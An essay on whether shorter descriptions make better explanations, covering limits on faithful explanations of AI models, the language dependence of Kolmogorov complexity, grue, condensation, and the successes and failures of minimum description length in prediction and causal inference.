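So far, every description of a language model has been approximate. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that in many cases it has to be. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate, as precisely as we like, the probability of every output the model might give. Let Q(y | x) be the model's probability of output y for input x, and let ℓ be the length of the explanation in bits. Then

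log2(1/Q(y | x)) + ℓ + 2 log2(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c.

Here C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x, a version of Kolmogorov complexity. The constant c depends on the programming language and on the program that reads the explanation, but not on the model, the input or the output. The explanation and the right answer, encoded with the model's help, cannot together be much shorter than the shortest program for the answer.

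The inequality holds because the explanation and the encoded answer form a two-part code for y, and, as with Kolmogorov's sets, such a code can't be shorter than the shortest program by more than a constant. The term 2 log2(ℓ + 1) accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends. The inequality also holds on average over inputs and outputs.

For a single short answer, the inequality is weak, because C(y | x) is never much more than the length of the answer. It is stronger when we treat a long list of questions as one input. Suppose a model correctly and with certainty answers a million yes-or-no questions whose answers follow no pattern. Encoding the answers with the model takes no bits. A completely faithful explanation must then be about a million bits long, because it contains all the answers.

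Suzuki and Wang conclude that four conditions cannot all hold: the environment is complex, the model performs well in it, the explanation of the model is complete and faithful, and that explanation is short enough for people to understand. A long explanation with a regular pattern is not an exception, because a short program that prints it could replace it.

However, an environment that is complex in their sense doesn't always require a long explanation. If the million answers were independent coin tosses, the shortest program for them would have about a million bits. But the best possible model would give each answer a probability of one half, and we could explain that model completely in a sentence. Encoding the answers would take a million bits, so the inequality would hold however short the explanation was. The explanation has to be long only if the model predicts much better than a short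 description of its behaviour could. In response to a similar worry, Suzuki and Wang say that the two quantities are not equal in general. That is true, but it doesn't tell us how much they differ for human language, and nobody can compute C(y | x) to find out.

The proof doesn't apply to explanations that cover only part of a model's behaviour, such as how it closes brackets or what makes it refuse a request. Another option is to explain a simpler model that performs less well, such as the language model that keeps only its important subcomponents and needs one-third of a bit more per token than the original. Suzuki and Wang recommend such partial explanations and think rules for AI should assume that no explanation will be completely faithful.

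The theorem leaves open how short an explanation could be if a small error were allowed. Most researchers would be content with such an explanation, so the theorem doesn't show that their work must fail. It also doesn't account for computing time, so a short program that repeats a model's training, like the one for AlphaZero, would count as a completely faithful explanation.

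## How far the score depends on the chosen language

The limit that Suzuki and Wang prove includes a constant that depends on the programming language. Such a constant appears whenever we measure an explanation by the length of a program or a sentence, because the same content can be short in one language and long in another. We can ignore the constant if it is small compared with the differences between rival explanations, but often it is not.

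### The invariance theorem

Let K_U(s) be the Kolmogorov complexity of the string s on the universal machine U, and let K_V(s) be its complexity on another universal machine, V. The invariance theorem states that there is a constant c, which depends on the two machines but not on s, such that

K_U(s) ≤ K_V(s) + c for every string s.

The proof uses the fact that U is universal, which means that some string x works as an interpreter for V. When U reads x followed by any program for V, it prints what V would print. Let p be the shortest program that makes V print s. Then U prints s when it reads x followed by p, so the shortest program for s on U is at most as long as x and p together. The length of the shortest such interpreter can therefore serve as c. Swapping the machines gives the opposite inequality with its own constant.

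The two constants can be very unequal. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, starts with an ordinary universal machine and a string of a million coin tosses, which almost certainly has no short program. He then defines a rigged machine that prints the million tosses if its program is the single digit 0, and runs the rest of the program on the ordinary machine if the first digit is 1. The rigged machine is also universal, and needs only one extra digit to imitate the ordinary one. But an interpreter that lets the ordinary machine imitate the rigged one must contain all the tosses, so it is about a million bits long. The string therefore has a complexity of about a million bits on the ordinary machine and 1 bit on the rigged one.

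With enough data, a fixed constant stops mattering. If we toss the bent coin a million times instead of a thousand, stating its bias saves about 531,000 bits, and no interpreter of ordinary size could cancel that saving. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that the theorem guarantees the complexity per digit becomes the same on any two fixed machines as a sequence grows, but that the two complexities can differ by any amount if we choose the machines after fixing the sequence.

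### Reversing the order of two explanations

Comparing two written explanations falls under the second situation, because the texts are finite and already exist. Suppose explanation A has a shorter program than explanation B on some universal machine. Müller's construction gives a new machine that prints B if its program is 0, and otherwise reads a 1 and runs the rest on the old machine. B now takes 1 bit, and A takes one bit more than before, which is at least 2. So for any two explanations, some universal machine puts them in the opposite order.

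For Hilton's circuit, the full explanation had a total surprise of 23 bits, and the explanation that mentions only the final OR gate had about 107. Suppose we wrote both explanations as programs and found the same gap of 84 bits. A change of language could lengthen the first program by up to one constant and shorten the second by up to the other, so the first is certain to stay shorter only if the gap is larger than the sum of the two constants. Even in very compact languages, an interpreter for another general-purpose language takes a few hundred bits, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the full explanation stays shorter.

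This is a worst case. Two languages that engineers designed for describing circuits would probably differ by much less than a few hundred bits on such a small example. But to rely on that, we have to judge which languages are reasonable, and the score was supposed to replace such judgements.

### Grue and the one-word theory

The philosopher Nelson Goodman found the same difficulty in everyday language in the 1950s. He called a thing "grue" if we have already observed it and it is green, or if we have not yet observed it and it is blue. Every emerald we have observed is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colours for the next emerald we observe.

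Whether green is simpler than grue depends on which words a language starts with. In English, grue seems more complicated because its definition mentions observation. But people who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if observed and green if not, would find "green" more complicated, because they would have to define it as "grue if observed and bleen if not".

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) restates the puzzle with programs. After ten zeros, we expect another zero. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two lines, and one that prints ten zeros and then only ones takes about six, so Solomonoff's method should also predict another zero. But in a "gruesome" language with a basic symbol that stands for 0 in the first ten places and for 1 after that, the program for ten zeros followed by ones is the shorter one. If the difference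 is 20 bits in each language and we consider only these two programs, the odds are about a million to one for another zero using Python, and about a million to one for a one using the gruesome language.

David Lewis described an extreme case of the problem in 1983. He held that the laws of nature are the axioms of whichever true theory best combines simplicity with strength. But any theory, however complicated, can be reduced to "everything is F" by introducing a predicate F that applies to all things in a world where the theory is true and to nothing in any other world. Lewis therefore proposed measuring simplicity only in a language whose basic predicates stand for natural properties, such as mass or charge, which make things genuinely alike. That rules out F and grue, but we must already know which properties are natural before we can measure simplicity.

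MDL has a partial defence, because the sender and receiver fix their code before the data arrive. Someone who invents F afterwards has to send its definition, which is as long as the theory. A rigged machine is also little threat if it was chosen blindly, because someone who built a million random binary digits into it before the coin was tossed would have a 1 in 2^1,000,000 chance of picking the right ones. Grue is harder to exclude, because a community could have had the word all along, and it would fit every emerald so far exactly as well as "green" does.

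### The search for a natural machine

Müller's rigged machine suggests a way to tell natural machines from unnatural ones. The ordinary machine needs a million extra bits to simulate the rigged one, but the rigged machine can simulate the ordinary one with a single digit. Perhaps we could weight each machine by how easily other machines simulate it, then use those weights to average a string's complexity over all machines.

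Müller turns this idea into a random walk. We start at some universal machine and feed it a random binary digit. That digit can affect how the machine treats the rest of its input, so after reading it the machine amounts to a new one. If both possible digits lead to universal machines, we follow either with probability 1/2, and if only one does, we follow that one. We then repeat the step from the new machine. The walk might settle into spending a fixed share of its time at each machine, with larger shares at those that are easy to reach, and these shares would be the weights.

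Müller proves that no such long-run shares of time exist for the set of all universal machines. His counterexample is an endless series of machines, M1, M2, M3, .... Machine i reads i digits. If all are zeros, it turns into an ordinary machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the series. The chance of leaving the series is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third, so the chance of never leaving is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × ..., or about 0.29. A walk that stays in the series never returns to an earlier machine, so in the long run the share of time at every machine is zero. He compares the series to a computer virus, because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

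Some smaller sets of machines do have stable shares, but then we must choose a set. Suppose we take one and rename the outputs of all its machines by a computable rule that pairs strings one to one. The renamed set has the same shares, and each string now has the probability its partner had before. The theory gives no reason to prefer the original set to the renamed one. One such renaming flips every digit after the tenth, which turns a long string of zeros into ten zeros followed by ones. This renaming swaps the ordinary and gruesome languages, so we cannot distinguish them by any criterion that doesn't depend on what the digits stand for.

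Renaming happens in practice too. To measure the complexity of a gas's state, we must first write the state as a string, and we can list the particles' positions before or after their velocities. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. His theorems cover only his own method, so the general conclusion rests on the argument about renaming. That argument seems to me to rule out purely formal criteria, but it doesn't rule out criteria that use facts about the world.

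### Choosing a machine as choosing assumptions

If no machine is neutral, we need to know what we assume when we choose one. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, addresses this by rewriting Solomonoff's method as a Bayesian one, which starts with a weight for each hypothesis. He concludes that the method's apparent preference for simplicity is better understood as the assumption that the process that produces the data is effective, which roughly means that a computer could carry it out.

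His later chapter supports this with a theorem. Feeding random digits to universal machines produces Solomonoff's predictors and gives short programs large weights. Mixing hypotheses with any computable set of positive weights produces exactly the same class of predictors, without any reference to programs or their lengths. Choosing a machine is therefore equivalent to choosing prior weights. The method is reliable in the long run because it gives every computable hypothesis some weight, even if the large weights go to hypotheses that no one would call simple.

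Sterkenburg also points out that every prediction method a computer can run corresponds to some code, so it prefers whatever is short in that code. The advice to prefer simple hypotheses therefore has no content until we name a code. He thinks arguments that one machine is the most natural "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases", the assumptions that make a learning method work on some data and fail on others.

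Choosing a description language is like supplying a ranking in default logic, where two extensions were tied until somebody ranked them. But the language's vocabulary already contains the ranking, which makes it easier to overlook. Modern MDL reduces this problem by using minimax codes, which don't need codewords for individual hypotheses, but the analyst still chooses the family of hypotheses.

### Hilton's circuit with other reference classes

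In surprise accounting, the reference class has the same role as the language. Hilton counts the final OR gate as 1 bit, which assumes a class with equal numbers of AND and OR gates. If nine out of ten gates in the class were ORs, the same gate would count as only 0.15 bits.

Suppose instead that the class has six equally common types of gate: AND, OR, XOR (which outputs TRUE if exactly one input is TRUE) and their negations. Noticing the final OR then takes log2 6, or 2.58 bits. For each of the seven pairs of gates in the two halves, only one of the six types makes the lower gate the counterpart of the upper one, so each comparison also takes 2.58 bits. The 15 comparisons of NOT gates take 15 bits as before.

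We could also choose a class that contains only circuits whose two halves always give opposite outputs, which a final OR combines. Every circuit in this class outputs TRUE for every input, so describing this behaviour takes no bits and there is nothing to explain.

| Reference class | No explanation | Only the final OR | Full pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND and OR | 256 | 107.25 | 23 |
| Six types of gate | 256 | 108.8 | 35.7 |
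| Only circuits with opposite halves and a final OR | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Going from two gate types to six does not change the ranking, and the explanation still meets ARC's test for completeness. With six types, Hilton's construction would have fixed 35.7 bits of choices instead of 23, so the explanation still takes as many bits as went into building the circuit. This suggests that moderate changes of class affect the bit totals more than the ranking or the test result.

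The third class is Lewis's predicate F in another form. All the information about the pattern is in the class, which adds nothing to the description length. We could also count the bits needed to specify the class, and picking it out from among Hilton's circuits takes 23 bits. But this measures the class relative to a wider one, which somebody has to choose.

The estimation method can hide information in the same way. The single switch for all the correlations in a circuit did this by replacing a table of m × m bits, for m wires, with 1 bit. We could also build every correlation but one into the method and count only the missing one in the explanation's length. In both cases the estimate stays the same, and only the line between method and explanation moves.

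When a reader asked about the surprise assigned to the OR gate, Hilton agreed that the choice of reference class was somewhat arbitrary and called this an obstacle to formalizing surprise accounting. He added that ARC wants to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, and perhaps subjective ones that don't correspond to exact probabilities. ARC was preparing a paper on these questions, but Hilton said the central problem remained unresolved.

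A trained network has at least one obvious candidate for the language, the random distribution from which its initial weights are drawn. Engineers fix this distribution before anyone asks for an explanation, so nobody can adjust it to favour a particular one. But it would not suit facts about the training data, such as the link between "Barack" and "Obama".

### Waiting for more data

Defenders of Solomonoff's method reply that the choice of machine makes no difference in the long run. If machine V can imitate machine U with an interpreter of c bits, then V gives every string at least 2^(−c) times the probability that U gives it. A code based on V never needs more than c bits beyond what a code based on U needs, however long the sequence is. In the example with ten zeros, someone who uses the gruesome language is surprised by the eleventh zero and needs about 20 bits to encode it. After that,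 both languages give zeros the higher probability.

The predictions of two Solomonoff priors also converge. Neth explains that as data accumulate, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event shrinks to zero with probability one. Exceptions exist for every pair of machines, but their total probability is zero.

This is a good answer for someone who will go on observing the same sequence indefinitely. But after any finite number of green emeralds, some machine still favours blue for the next one, and the theorem gives us no reason to avoid that machine.

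It is also of limited use for comparing explanations. Hilton's circuit has 256 outputs, and once we have seen them all, we can't collect more data. With a language model we can always collect more behaviour, and an explanation that predicts it badly will eventually score worse than a better one by more than any constant. But if two explanations predict the behaviour equally well, we have to choose between them by length, and more data won't change the difference. If one is 84 bits longer, the gap stays at 84 bits, because new behaviour adds the same number of bits to both totals.

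In practice we can only approximate Solomonoff's predictions, for example by limiting how long each program may run. Neth's main objection is that convergence is then no longer guaranteed.

He relies on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any prediction method that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by calculating the method's probabilities for the next digit at each step and choosing a digit to which it gives at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because the method is, but the method never predicts it better than a coin toss would and gives the whole sequence a probability of zero. Another computable method may predict the same sequence perfectly.

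Suppose one method treats all digits as fair coin tosses and another gives probability 1 to every digit being zero. After a million zeros, the first still gives the next zero a probability of 1/2, while the second gives it a probability of 1. Neither is a good approximation to Solomonoff's method, but more careful approximations are also computable, so each gives zero probability to some sequences. If these sequences differ between two methods, one method can give a nonzero probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as shared evidence accumulates.

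We could guarantee convergence by accepting only approximations that rule out the same sequences. But this would exclude some computable patterns in advance, and Solomonoff meant his method to exclude none. So the reply works best for ideal predictors, which nobody can build.

### Notation as an empirical hypothesis

Many grammars fit the limited number of sentences a child hears. In the 1960s the linguists Noam Chomsky and Morris Halle proposed that children arrive at the grammar that is shortest in a particular notation. The notation is then part of a theory about the human mind, so the choice of notation can be wrong.

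Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) has an example with English auxiliary verbs, as in "might have been singing". An auxiliary phrase always has a tense and may add a modal such as "might", a form of "have", and a form of "be", always in that order. Each of the last three can be present or absent, which gives eight patterns. Listing them takes 20 symbols. If parentheses mark optional items, a single rule with four symbols covers them all:

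Tense (Modal) (Perfect) (Progressive).

We could just as easily invent a notation that shortens a different kind of regularity, such as word orders that rotate by moving the first word to the end. Neither notation is logically better. Chomsky claimed that children look for the patterns the earlier notation shortens, not for rotations, and that human languages contain those patterns for this reason. His claim goes beyond the sentences used to formulate it, so evidence from other languages can count for or against it.

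*The Sound Pattern of English* (Chomsky and Halle, 1968) applies the idea to speech sounds. It describes each sound by features, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate, and measures a rule's length by the number of features it mentions. A rule about all nasal sounds is shorter than a rule about an arbitrary collection of sounds, so the notation predicts that rules like the first are common in the world's languages.

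In the last chapter of *The Sound Pattern of English*, Chomsky and Halle acknowledged a serious flaw. Swapping plus and minus for the features throughout their description of English would leave its length unchanged, but the result would describe a system unlike any human language. This is Müller's renaming problem, though in this case facts about human languages could decide between the two descriptions. Chomsky and Halle added conventions under which the normal value of a feature, such as vocal cord vibration in vowels, no longer adds to the length.

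Sterkenburg discusses work by Mingard and colleagues, who gave neural networks random weights and recorded which functions they computed. Functions that a standard compression program could shorten were far more common, and a function's probability roughly halved with each extra bit of compressed length. Sterkenburg finds this interesting but objects to treating that program as a measure of simplicity in general. He thinks the finding identifies one particular bias, and that the next step is to learn which kinds of data it suits.

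Of the three replies, I think this one best describes how we come to trust a description language in practice. But a language that we choose because its predictions succeed is part of our theory of the subject, so we can't use it to compare that theory neutrally with its rivals. The reply also doesn't rule out "grue", because a notation built on "grue" can have passed every test that ours has passed. Goodman's own solution was to prefer words that people have often used in successful predictions, which he called entrenched. "Green" is entrenched and "grue" is not, but that is because of how people have used the words, not because "green" is simpler.

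### Condensation

The third reply is that good descriptions of the same data have to agree, whatever language they use. The most general result of this kind comes from Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Guests arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk answers them from a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. The clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the guest's questions, and we want the clerk to carry as little text as possible.

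A notebook with several tags holds information that several answers share. For example, questions about fluids and animal populations both require differential equations. If each subject's notebook explained these equations separately, the clerk would have to carry the explanation twice for a guest who asked about both subjects.

Suppose a friend writes three letters. One coin toss decides whether all three are in English or French, and a separate toss for each letter decides whether its greeting is formal or informal. Recording the language and the three greetings takes 4 bits. The table compares three ways of storing this information by the number of bits a clerk must fetch to answer a question about one, two or three letters.

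| Notebooks | One letter | Two letters | Three letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook for everything | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One for each letter | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| One for the language and one for each greeting | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bits in the answer itself | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Ordinary compression uses only the last column, so it cannot distinguish the first arrangement from the third. Condensation selects the third, in which the clerk never carries more bits than the answer contains. Eisenstat calls such an arrangement perfect. In his theory the notebooks are latent variables, which are quantities assumed in a model to account for what we observe. The number of bits in a notebook is its entropy given the contents of any notebooks with broader tags. The clerk always fetches those as well, so the narrower notebook doesn't need to repeat what they contain.

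In its exact case, the objectivity theorem concerns two perfect arrangements of the same data. For any set of questions, the notebooks in one arrangement whose tags include the whole set, taken together, completely determine the contents of the notebooks in the other arrangement whose tags include that set.

The theorem compares collections because single notebooks can differ. Instead of recording whether a greeting is formal, a notebook could record whether "formal" and "English" have the same truth value. This also takes 1 bit, and anyone who also has the notebook about the language can still work out the greeting. Neither version of the notebook determines the other by itself, but it does when combined with the notebook about the language.

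Entropy depends only on probabilities, so it is the same whether a notebook contains "English" or "not French". The renaming that made Müller's search for a natural machine fail therefore does not affect the theorem.

### Dice and the conditions for agreement

A perfect arrangement is possible only if each observation on its own reveals every shared variable that affects it, as each letter reveals its language. This is rare, so Eisenstat has also worked on an approximate version, which he illustrates with dice.

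Suppose we draw several dice with unknown biases from a bag and roll them many times. Each observation is the sum of two dice, and we know which two. The natural latent variables are the biases of the dice, plus a private variable for each observation that contains whatever the biases don't determine. Many sums together nearly determine each bias, though no single sum reveals it.

An arrangement counts as almost perfect if it meets three conditions:

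- It doesn't have too many latent variables.
- We can recover each shared variable, with little uncertainty, from any sufficiently large group of the observations it affects.
- The variables are nearly independent of each other, apart from connections through variables with broader tags.

For the dice, this requires many more observations than dice, and each sum must include only a few dice. The pairs must also be well mixed. If two dice always appeared together, swapping their biases would not change the distribution of any sum, so we could not tell from the data which die had which bias.

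Variables are well separated if, for any two shared variables, at least one affects many observations that the other does not. If two almost perfect arrangements both have well-separated variables, those variables match one to one, and each nearly determines its counterpart. Two analysts who organised the sums well would therefore both find the biases of the individual dice, even if one wrote them as probabilities and the other as odds.

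The two arrangements agree less closely when their variables are not well separated. If only one arrangement has this problem, its variables fall into groups, and each group matches one variable in the other. If both have it, a small set of variables in one still determines each variable in the other, but we cannot pair the variables.

Eisenstat's example of this is a random walk, in which a point moves up or down by one at each step. One analyst might summarise the walk by its position halfway through, then at the quarter marks, and so on, while another might divide it at other times. Both summaries are good. A few positions in the second nearly determine any position in the first from around the same time, but no position in one corresponds exactly to a position in the other.

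Pictures are a harder case. Suppose one variable describes the overall shape of a tree and another describes one of its branches. To separate them, we must be able to infer the tree's shape without looking at the branch. This is easy for a tiny branch but gets harder as the branch makes up more of the tree. Eisenstat sees reason to expect that the colours in many natural scenes won't satisfy even a relaxed version of his conditions. He also leaves open how well the theory works for magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism, where patterns of all sizes occur together.

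Demski adds other limitations. For some data, not even an approximately perfect arrangement exists. The theory counts the text the clerk fetches but ignores storage and the work of using the text. Its results also depend on guests asking several questions at once and on the rule about tags, which Demski finds artificial. If each guest asked only one question, we could write a separate notebook for every answer and would not need shared ones.

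The theorem also takes the list of questions as given. Demski notes that dividing our observations into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme on them. Two people who divide them differently may find different latent variables, and each may have the best arrangement for their own list. According to Demski, Eisenstat is looking for concepts that different agents can share, without assuming there is one correct way to represent the world.

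### Natural latents

John Wentworth's work on natural latents has a similar purpose and a simpler structure. A natural latent is a single variable that makes the observations independent of each other once we know it, and that we can recover from any one of them. In the example with the letters, the language is a natural latent. A weaker version requires only that we can recover the variable from all the observations but one. The bias of a coin approximately satisfies this after a thousand tosses, because leaving out one toss hardly changes our estimate.

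Two natural latents for the same observations determine each other. This follows from the condensation result as the special case where one notebook has all the tags and every other notebook has one. Condensation can also handle information that only some of the observations share, but its guarantee applies to collections of variables.

The main assumption of *Natural Latents* is that two agents, Alice and Bob, give the same probability to every possible set of observations, though they may use different latent variables. The objectivity theorem also requires this, since it compares two arrangements of one probability distribution. People who expect the next emerald to be green and people who expect it to be grue don't satisfy this assumption, because they disagree about its colour. We can use these theorems to show that two agents who already make the same predictions must have similar concepts,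 but not to decide which predictions to make.

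## Whether shorter explanations are better explanations

Even if everyone used the same language, the shortest explanation could still be a bad one. We can test whether shorter explanations are better by checking whether they also predict new observations, identify causes and help people understand.

### When the truth is on the list

The clearest results concern prediction. Barron and Cover proved in *Minimum complexity density estimation* (1991) that the hypothesis with the shortest two-part message converges to the true distribution if that distribution is among the hypotheses.

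A false hypothesis can give a shorter total description than the true one because its codeword is shorter or because it happens to fit the data well. The saving from a shorter codeword is fixed, so enough data will outweigh it. A chance fit is harder to rule out, because some hypothesis on a long list will fit well by chance. But the chance that a particular false hypothesis encodes the data in at least k fewer bits than the true one is at most 2^(−k), and at most 2^k hypotheses can have codewords of k bits. Specifying a false hypothesis that fits well by chance therefore takes about as many bits as it saves in encoding the data.

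Barron and Cover also use what they call the index of resolvability to bound the speed of convergence. For each hypothesis, we divide the length of its codeword by the number of observations, then add the extra bits per observation needed to encode the data using that hypothesis instead of the true distribution. The index is the smallest of these sums. If the true distribution has a codeword of 100 bits, the index is at most 0.1 bits after 1,000 observations and 0.001 bits after 100,000.

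This bound requires a penalty for each hypothesis that is slightly larger than the length of its codeword. If the penalty equals the codeword length, MDL still finds the truth eventually, but Zhu and Srebro (2025) point out in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* that no fixed number of observations is enough for every problem.

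### When every hypothesis is wrong

*Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) showed that minimum description length (MDL) can keep failing no matter how much data is available when every candidate hypothesis is false.

In a simplified version of their problem, a fair coin flip determines whether each example has the label "yes" or "no", and each example also has an endless list of yes-or-no features. The first feature matches the label 80% of the time. Each of the others matches it 65% of the time, and their errors are independent. A hypothesis names one feature and predicts that the label will match it, so the best hypothesis names the first feature and is wrong 20% of the time.

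With 1,000 examples, naming the first feature takes about 3 bits and correcting its errors takes about 720. Any other feature has a chance of 0.65^1000, or about 2^(−622), of matching all 1,000 labels. But the list is endless, so one of the first 2^622 or so probably matches them all. Naming that feature takes about 640 bits, and there are no errors to correct. Its total is about 80 bits shorter, so MDL selects it, although it will be wrong on 35% of new examples. The difference grows with the number of examples, so more data make this mistake more certain.

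The earlier argument about luck fails here because it compares each hypothesis with the truth, which is not one of the hypotheses. A majority vote over many features would predict the label almost perfectly, but no hypothesis combines features.

Grünwald and Langford proved that if the best classifier is wrong 20% of the time, the one MDL chooses can have an error rate close to 36% however much data it gets. Zhu and Srebro found the exact worst case, which is

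1 − 2^(−H),

where H is the average number of bits per label needed to correct the best classifier's errors. This gives 39% when the best error rate is 20%, and 5.4% when it is 1%. The result is always below 50% if the best classifier does better than chance, so short messages still guarantee some ability to predict.

A better description language would not solve the problem. Grünwald and Langford show that MDL can fail even if we draw the best classifier at random with the same probabilities that determine the codeword lengths. In *Safe learning*, Grünwald (2010) describes a case in which a hypothesis very close to the truth has a prior probability of 1/2, and therefore a codeword of one bit.

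Multiplying the length of each codeword by a weight does help. Zhu and Srebro prove that the error falls to the lowest possible level if this weight grows with the square root of the number of examples. With 1,000 examples the weight is about 32, so naming the lucky feature takes more than 20,000 bits. However, the weighted sum is no longer the length of any message. Good prediction here requires a much stronger preference for simple hypotheses than description length provides. *Safe learning* is part of a line of work on adjusting MDL and Bayesian methods for this situation. *Bayesian Inconsistency under Misspecification* tests a later method of Grünwald's that learns such a weight from the data. In regression experiments, the method did about as well as standard Bayesian prediction when the model was right and much better when it was wrong.

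### Compression and generalization in neural networks

Neural networks can have enough parameters to memorise their training data, but often predict new data well. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to explain this with prequential coding, in which a network encodes each block of labels after training on the earlier blocks. The regret is the total number of bits this encoding uses minus the number the final network would need for the same labels.

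They prove that the average regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, under a code that gives short codewords to weights the training procedure is likely to produce from the given inputs. The proof requires the network to give the training labels at least as high a probability as would someone who knew only the inputs, the final weights and the training procedure. This condition fails if the network has memorised so much that its weights reveal the labels, and nobody can check it directly for a real network.

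Yang and colleagues then derive a limit on the number of test errors, but it never rules out any result. The theorem treats the training and test sets as a random split of one collection. Suppose there are three training examples and two test examples, and the network is wrong on two of the five. The chance that both errors fall in the test set is 1/10. The theorem excludes only results whose probability is below 1/10 multiplied by further factors smaller than one, so it allows a network that gets every training example right and every test example wrong, however small the regret. The same calculation works for sets of any size, and a second version of the theorem, for training that involves chance, has the same weakness.

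The evidence for a connection therefore comes from the experiments. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and varied their depth and training settings. They compared the regret with the generalization gap, or how much worse a network does on test images than on training images. Among networks with a training accuracy above 85%, the correlation between the two was 0.92, compared with 0.84 for the best earlier measure. The correlation was similarly strong in 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

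Part of this correlation is automatic. The blocks grow in size, so networks that have already trained on at least half of the images encode about half of the total, and their performance on each new block is a test on unseen data. The regret is still useful because it can be calculated without setting any data aside, but it provides little evidence about whether networks with shorter descriptions predict better.

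A small gap can also mean that a network has learned nothing and does equally badly on both sets. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines excess description length as the number of bits needed to encode the training labels during training, minus the number the final network would need for the same number of new labels. Unlike regret, which subtracts the number it would need for the training labels, this measure separates memorising from learning a rule. Suppose a network memorises 1,000 labels decided by coin tosses. Encoding them takes about 1,000 bits during training and almost none afterwards, so the regret is about 1,000 bits. New labels still take at least one bit each, so the excess description length is zero or less. If the labels instead follow a rule that the network learns perfectly after 100 bits, both measures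 are about 100 bits.

### The flagpole and its shadow

An explanation can predict perfectly and still get the causes wrong. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that to explain a fact is to deduce it from laws of nature and other facts. In the 1960s, Sylvain Bromberger raised a problem that philosophers now usually illustrate with a flagpole. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a shadow of 17.3 metres. We can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, and this explains the shadow. We can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, but this doesn't explain the height, which was set by whoever built the pole.

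Total description length has the same problem because it is the same whichever of two things we record first, as with the records of loaded guns and deaths.

In 2010, Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf proposed a way to use description length to tell cause from effect. They assume that the distribution of the cause and the mechanism that produces the effect are independent, so knowing one doesn't shorten the description of the other. If we separately describe one variable's distribution and how the other variable depends on it, the total should then be shortest when we start with the cause.

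Suppose that builders make flagpoles only in whole metres. A description that starts with the heights needs a set of whole numbers and a rule that multiplies each by 1.73 to give the length of the shadow. A description that starts with the effect, the shadows, is longer because it must include 1.73 twice, first to describe lengths such as 13.9, 15.6 and 17.3 metres as multiples of 1.73, and again in the rule for calculating heights from shadows.

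Nobody can compute the shortest descriptions, so practical methods use codes based on a limited list of formulas. Suppose X is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and Y is X plus 0 or 1, depending on a coin toss. Encoding 1,000 values of X takes 3,322 bits, and encoding the matching values of Y given X takes another 1,000. If we encode Y first, a code that treats its eleven possible values as equally likely takes 3,459 bits, and encoding X given Y again takes 1,000. Starting with the cause, X, therefore saves 137 bits. We could improve the reverse code by noting that Y is rarely 1 or 11 and that either value determines X, but stating these exceptions also takes bits.

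Researchers test such methods on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, about 100 real data sets whose causal direction is known, such as the altitude and temperature of weather stations. Guessing would be right half the time. Joris Mooij and colleagues reported in 2016 that a method based on a similar asymmetry, in which the errors are independent of the cause, was right about 63% of the time, give or take 10 points. Alexander Marx and Jilles Vreeken reported about 80% for Slope, which fits several kinds of curve in both directions and compares the code lengths. Many of the pairs come from the same few dozen sources, so these percentages are less certain than they would be if the pairs were independent.

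The methods also need strong assumptions. Most assume that one variable causes the other and that nothing else causes both. Hot weather increases both ice cream sales and drownings, but a method that only compares the two directions would still conclude that one causes the other. If the relation is a straight line and both the cause and the errors have a normal distribution, the two directions are equally simple and the data cannot distinguish them. Code length can thus be evidence about causes only when combined with an assumption about how causes and mechanisms are related.

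### Unification and understanding

Some philosophers think explanations are good because they connect many facts. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation. For instance, the theory that gases consist of moving molecules accounts for several gas laws that would otherwise be separate.

Counting facts is difficult, since we can join any two into one sentence. Philip Kitcher therefore counted patterns of argument. On his view, an argument is an explanation if it belongs to the collection of arguments that derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns. This is close to a two-part code, in which we state each pattern once and then give only the details of each case.

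Kitcher used this idea to solve the flagpole problem. Explaining a thing's size by how it came about works for flagpoles, trees and objects in the dark. Calculating size from a shadow works only for things that cast shadows, so we would still need the first pattern of explanation for everything else. Adding the shadow pattern would give us more patterns but no new conclusions.

The solution doesn't work in every case. Eric Barnes objected in 1992 that the laws of mechanics work backwards in time as well as forwards. We can use the present positions and speeds of the Sun, Moon and Earth to calculate that an eclipse happened a thousand years ago. The calculation uses the same laws as a prediction and covers as many cases. But the Moon's position today doesn't explain the ancient eclipse, so unification is not sufficient for explanation.

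Victor Gijsbers argued in 2007 that unification is not necessary for explanation either. Sometimes we understand more after dividing what we had treated as one thing. Doctors now distinguish a form of diabetes in which the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin from one in which the body responds poorly to insulin, so they need two accounts where one seemed enough. MDL handles this case better than a count of patterns does, because the second account can shorten the encoding of patients' records by more bits than it takes to state. But the eclipse example is as much of a problem for MDL as for Kitcher.

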